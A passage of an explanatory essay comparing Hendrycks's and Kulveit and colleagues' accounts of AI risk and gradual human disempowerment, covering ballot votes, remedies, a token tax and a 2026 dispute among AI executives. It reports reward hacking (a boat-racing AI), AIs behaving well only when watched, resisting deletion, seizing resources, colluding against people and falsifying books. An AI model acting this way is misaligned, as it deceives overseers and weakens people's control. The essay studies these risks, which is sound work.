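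The researchers also acknowledge that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without this kind of harm. A purchasing manager whose beliefs are perfectly accurate can still lose her job to an AI. They don't count losing a skill as disempowering unless people need it to see the world accurately or act on their values, as with sailors who use satellite navigation instead of the stars. But skills are central to the 2025 argument, because institutions need people partly for their skills. If millions of people stopped learning to write contracts or keep accounts, they might not be disempowered by this definition, but firms would still need them less.

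### Votes against data centres

The evidence on explicit control, such as voting, is more encouraging. On 3 November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures about data centres, by CNBC's count. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026) reports that voters sided against data centres in almost all of them. According to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (November 2026), the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

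So ordinary voters can still defeat one of the world's richest industries when they care enough and can vote on the issue. The results also fit Jedlička's expectation that people would start resisting early, while they still have plenty of influence.

We can learn much less from these votes about implicit alignment. Voters won partly because the companies needed land and water from them, and permission to build in a particular place, while local officials needed their votes. Kulveit and colleagues would expect people to win in these conditions. No vote held in 2026 could test what happens when companies and governments need nothing from the people who object.

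Local votes may also change where data centres go more than how many there are, because a company that loses in one town can build in another that wants the tax revenue. When a firm replaces its clerks one at a time, or a ministry gradually gives its decisions to software, the change is harder to see than a building site, so people have nothing as obvious to vote against.

### Measuring influence directly

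No established index seems to measure how much influence people have over an economy or a state. Democracy scores come closest. The one Ross used is based on how a country chooses its leaders, who can compete for office and what limits the leaders' power, so a country could keep a perfect score while AI advisers made nearly all its decisions. HumanAgencyBench, a test that *Who's in Charge?* cites, rates AI assistants on how often they support people's agency, but it doesn't rate the institutions that use them.

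An index for the 2025 argument would have to measure how much institutions depend on people, as well as formal power. It could include the share of a state's revenue that comes from taxes on people's pay, how long a port or a hospital could keep running during a strike, and how many soldiers would have to refuse an order to prevent it from being carried out. Researchers could then check whether institutions treat people worse as that dependence falls.

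The dispute about oil suggests that researchers would need to compare countries that adopt AI quickly with similar countries that adopt it slowly. Looking only at whether life gets better or worse in the fast adopters would repeat the mistake that Andersen and Ross found, because conditions might be changing everywhere. Researchers would also have to wait, since oil took years to affect governments that had become rich from it, and no government yet gets most of its money from AI.

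## What each account says should be done

Both papers recommend acting before such evidence appears. Hendrycks wants governments to regulate AI before a disaster, whereas many aviation rules followed crashes. Kulveit and colleagues want research and limits on AI now, although they don't expect the limits to last.

### Building safer agents

Hendrycks's remedies act on both terms of the Price equation. Better training and inspection would correct bad traits as developers modify their AIs, while laws and treaties would make those traits less of an advantage. He expects every remedy to be imperfect, but hopes that several together will stop problems that any one of them would miss.

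Hendrycks starts with training objectives, the goals that developers reward. In one boat-racing game, an AI earned points for hitting targets along the course. It learned to keep circling past the same three targets, crashing into other boats and setting its own boat on fire, and never finished the race. Better objectives would close such loopholes. They would also need to avoid committing an AI to one mistaken view of right and wrong, so Hendrycks suggests that AIs simulate a "moral parliament". If people thought utilitarianism had a 40% chance of being right, and Kantianism and virtue ethics 30% each, the three theories would get delegates in those proportions. The utilitarian delegates might then drop a plan to replace people with digital minds in return for a promise to make people as happy as possible.

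However, rewards only affect behaviour that somebody sees. Hendrycks points out that societies have punished aggression for thousands of generations without eliminating it, partly because aggressive people behave well when they might get caught. He therefore wants safeguards inside the AI too. One is an artificial conscience, a separate module that checks the actions an agent is considering and blocks the immoral ones, even when nobody is watching. Other software could search an AI's neural network for deception or dangerous plans. Testing only for honesty wouldn't be enough, because an AI might sincerely believe its dangerous plan was safe.

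A conscience, like the instruction not to break the law, could put an agent at a disadvantage, so these safeguards would probably spread only if buyers or the law penalized anyone who removed them.

Hendrycks also advises against giving AIs rights in the next several decades. A right not to be deleted, for example, would make it harder for people to decide which AIs survive. To avoid wronging AIs, he says developers should not build any that can suffer or that deserve rights. This advice is hard to follow because there is no agreed test for suffering in a machine. If developers built such an AI by accident, his advice against AI rights would leave it without protection.

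### A coalition against defectors

Hendrycks's most unusual proposal is for AIs to police one another. He takes the idea from the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who argued that early human groups banded together to restrain would-be tyrants. Hendrycks calls the AI version a "Leviathan", after Thomas Hobbes's name for a state that people give some of their power to in exchange for protection.

Hendrycks proposes a group of many AIs with different goals, assisted by people. If one AI tried to seize money or computers, the others would act together to stop it. An AI that expected this would have less to gain from defecting, so selection would favour defectors less strongly. Hendrycks wants developers to build the technical means for such cooperation early. He points to the internet, whose designers left out security and whose users have depended on patches ever since.

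He concedes that the coalition works only while no single AI is stronger than all the others combined, which depends on how unequal they are. If the second strongest of ten AIs had half the power of the strongest, the third had a third, and so on, the strongest would have 34% of the total, and the other nine could restrain it. If the second had only a quarter of the strongest's power, the third a ninth, and so on, the strongest would have about 65%, and the others could not restrain it. The balance can also change quickly. If the AI with 34% doubled its power every year while the others grew by half, it would be stronger than the others combined within three years.

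The coalition's members could also collude against people, which Hendrycks says would be catastrophic. He proposes keeping the coalition dependent on people, for instance by designing AIs that can't work properly unless people are doing well. He compares this to coral, which shelters algae and receives as much as 90% of the organic material they make. But AIs without this requirement would be more efficient, so he expects evolutionary pressure to eventually produce AIs that get around it. He thinks the requirement might still help until people have a better idea of what to do.

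### Why limits on AI may not last

Kulveit and colleagues want to preserve people's influence over institutions, so most of their remedies are for institutions. They propose measuring how much influence people still have, and passing laws that require human oversight of critical decisions and restrict AIs from owning assets or taking part in markets. They also suggest taxing AI revenue progressively and using some of the money to subsidise human participation in important sectors.

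They describe such limits as stopgaps because following them means giving up something valuable, and the more valuable it is, the stronger the incentive to evade them. Suppose the law requires a person to approve every bank loan. A bank makes a million loans a year, and each approval costs $20 with a person or $1 with an AI. Breaking the rule saves $19 million a year, so if the chance of detection is 10%, the fine has to exceed $190 million to deter the bank. If AI then gets better at spotting bad borrowers and saves a further $80 per loan, the fine has to exceed $990 million. The bank could also technically comply by paying someone to click "approve" thousands of times a day.

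Countries face the same problem. If some kept people in charge and grew more slowly as a result, the most powerful economies might be the ones where people had the least influence.

Kulveit and colleagues therefore want to strengthen human influence as well as limit AI's. They suggest faster and more representative democratic processes, laws and research that people can understand without an AI, and better tools for forecasting the results of decisions. Sahoo makes a more detailed proposal for culture, in which assemblies of randomly selected citizens would set binding priorities for AI. The assemblies would work in 18-month cycles, which is slow compared with AI development, so companies would need permission before releasing any new kind of cultural AI.

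Kulveit and colleagues also suggest giving people AI delegates that argue for their interests and can keep up with other AIs. This might be the most useful idea on their list, but politicians would have more reason to persuade the delegates than the voters, and people might stop following politics themselves. More direct democracy is not a complete answer either. Kulveit and colleagues warn that it could leave the state more exposed to a culture that had already drifted.

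The last category in "Gradual Disempowerment" is research on aligning whole systems of people and AIs, which the paper calls "ecosystem alignment". It says nobody yet has a compelling picture of success, in which very capable AIs would fit into society while people kept real influence. This is partly why it says no one has a concrete, plausible plan. That leaves a government with only a research programme and some temporary measures.

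### A tax on tokens

Irwin and colleagues' proposal for a token tax shows what one of those measures might achieve. A token is a small piece of text, often part of a word, and AI companies already charge many customers by the token. The tax would be a percentage of these charges.

A tax on use has practical advantages over a tax on profits. In October 2026, *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali 2026) noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI paid no federal corporate income tax because they were not profitable. Companies can also move profits to low-tax countries. Revenue from a token tax would go to the customer's country, even if the model ran elsewhere.

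The cloud company that runs the model would count the tokens and report the tax to the government. If it couldn't verify the count from outside the model, it would charge a standard rate for that type of model. As a last resort, auditors would inspect how the model produced its answers. Irwin and colleagues admit that the first two methods still need research, so enforcement today would require the third. A company that ran an open model on its own computers could avoid the tax. To find such companies, Irwin and colleagues suggest looking into an international register of advanced chips.

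They would tax only final consumption, so AI services that one business sells to another would be exempt. The economists Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, also distinguish final services from productive investment, which governments usually try not to discourage. But the exemption makes the tax much less effective at protecting jobs. The firm that could replace a worker who costs $55,000, including payroll tax, with an AI that costs $53,000 would pay no token tax and still save $2,000. If the tax did apply to business use, and the AI company passed it on in full, a rate of about 4% would eliminate the saving.

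A bill in the US House of Representatives comes closer to this. Large AI companies would pay the greater of 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their AI revenue, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026). The rates would rise if unemployment went above 5%. Rep. Greg Casar's office, which announced the bill in August 2026, says it would help offset the tax break that companies get for automating a job. Even if the AI company passed the full 3% on to the firm in the example, the AI would cost $54,590, and the firm would still save $410.

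Neither version does much to restore the state's dependence on its citizens. A worker who earns $40,000 and pays $1,000 in token tax leaves the government $1,000 better off. If AI takes her job and the government pays her $40,000 instead, she may still pay the $1,000, but that only returns some of the government's own money. Supporting her costs the government $39,000, and it could save money by cutting her payments. Redistribution of this kind shifts the burden of supporting people from the economy to the state.

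Irwin and colleagues say governments should pass such taxes before they lose all incentive to look after their people. That is a good reason to act early, but a later government could keep the taxes and spend the money on something else.

The House bill would use the money to create jobs in areas such as construction, child care and elder care. This could preserve some dependence on people if parents and patients wanted human carers, because a strike by those carers would matter. But if machines could do the same work and nobody minded, the jobs would be another form of state support that the government could withdraw.

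A tax on what people consume also brings in less as their share of the economy shrinks. In the earlier illustration, people directed 90% of all spending at the start and 26% after 20 years. A 10% tax on everything they bought would raise 9% of total spending at first and 2.6% by the end. Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, expect a similar problem if autonomous AIs absorb a growing share of resources. Governments might then have to tax the AIs themselves, which would make governments depend even less on people.

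A token tax could still pay for schools or support people who lose their jobs. But it would mostly redistribute money, and would give people little new leverage over whoever collected the tax.

### Where the two programmes conflict

Both papers recommend easing competition between companies and between countries. Hendrycks calls for "unprecedented" international cooperation to remove competitive pressure, and Kulveit and colleagues say the limits they propose will work only if countries coordinate. A rule that applied to everyone could remove the advantage of less constrained agents and protect firms that wanted to keep their staff.

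However, an agreement to keep people in important jobs would be harder to maintain than a ban on AIs that deceive their owners. Hardly anyone wants to buy a deceptive AI, so the ban would cost honest companies little beyond the inspections. Keeping people in important jobs would require companies to give up AIs that work well, which would cost them more as AI improved.

The programmes conflict most clearly over AIs that serve their owners faithfully. Suppose a company gives the work of its 100 accountants to an AI. The AI falsifies one set of books in ten, so the company keeps 30 accountants to check its work. Better training then reduces the rate to one in a thousand, and the company keeps only three. For Hendrycks this is progress, because an agent that people rely on has become far more honest. On the 2025 account, the same change adds to the danger because the company no longer needs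 the other 27 accountants.

The AI Leviathan raises the same difficulty because, if it worked, AIs would take over part of the job of soldiers and police, who can refuse to act against the public. A coalition that protected people from rogue AIs could therefore make a government less dependent on people.

An AI delegate that secretly served someone else would be worse than none, so Kulveit and colleagues' programme depends on some of Hendrycks's succeeding. But a government that funded only research on safer agents might speed up the replacement of people, unless it also decided which jobs people should keep.

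### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about part of this problem, whether people should hand authority to AI. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

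Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. According to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), Amodei distinguished AI governing society, which he opposes, from AI completing a task such as designing a cancer drug. He accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing what they build. Axios stood by its report. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks, including that in "life-critical" cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He had also said that people should stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions.

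All three men say they oppose a handover of society, so their dispute is partly about who is sincere. Kulveit and colleagues' argument applies to all of their companies, because a handover can happen without anyone choosing it. A ministry could have AI draft rules, then handle appeals, then carry out inspections. Each step would delegate only one task, and a minister would still sign the final documents.

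Amodei named limits he might accept. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wrote that companies may need to restrict how autonomously AI builds the next generation of AI. This would address Hendrycks's worry that people will lose control over which AIs come next. Amodei also wrote that some uses of AI may have to slow down or stop while people adapt to losing their jobs. This second limit is closer to the 2025 argument, but it assumes people can adapt given enough time.

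Driving, one of Amodei's examples of a task, shows how hard it is to separate tasks from power. Self-driving vehicles could save many lives, and supporters of handing more decisions to AI often cite them. But driving also gave Canada's protesting truckers the leverage to bring the capital to a halt. Slower automation would give drivers time to find other work, but that work might not give them the same leverage.
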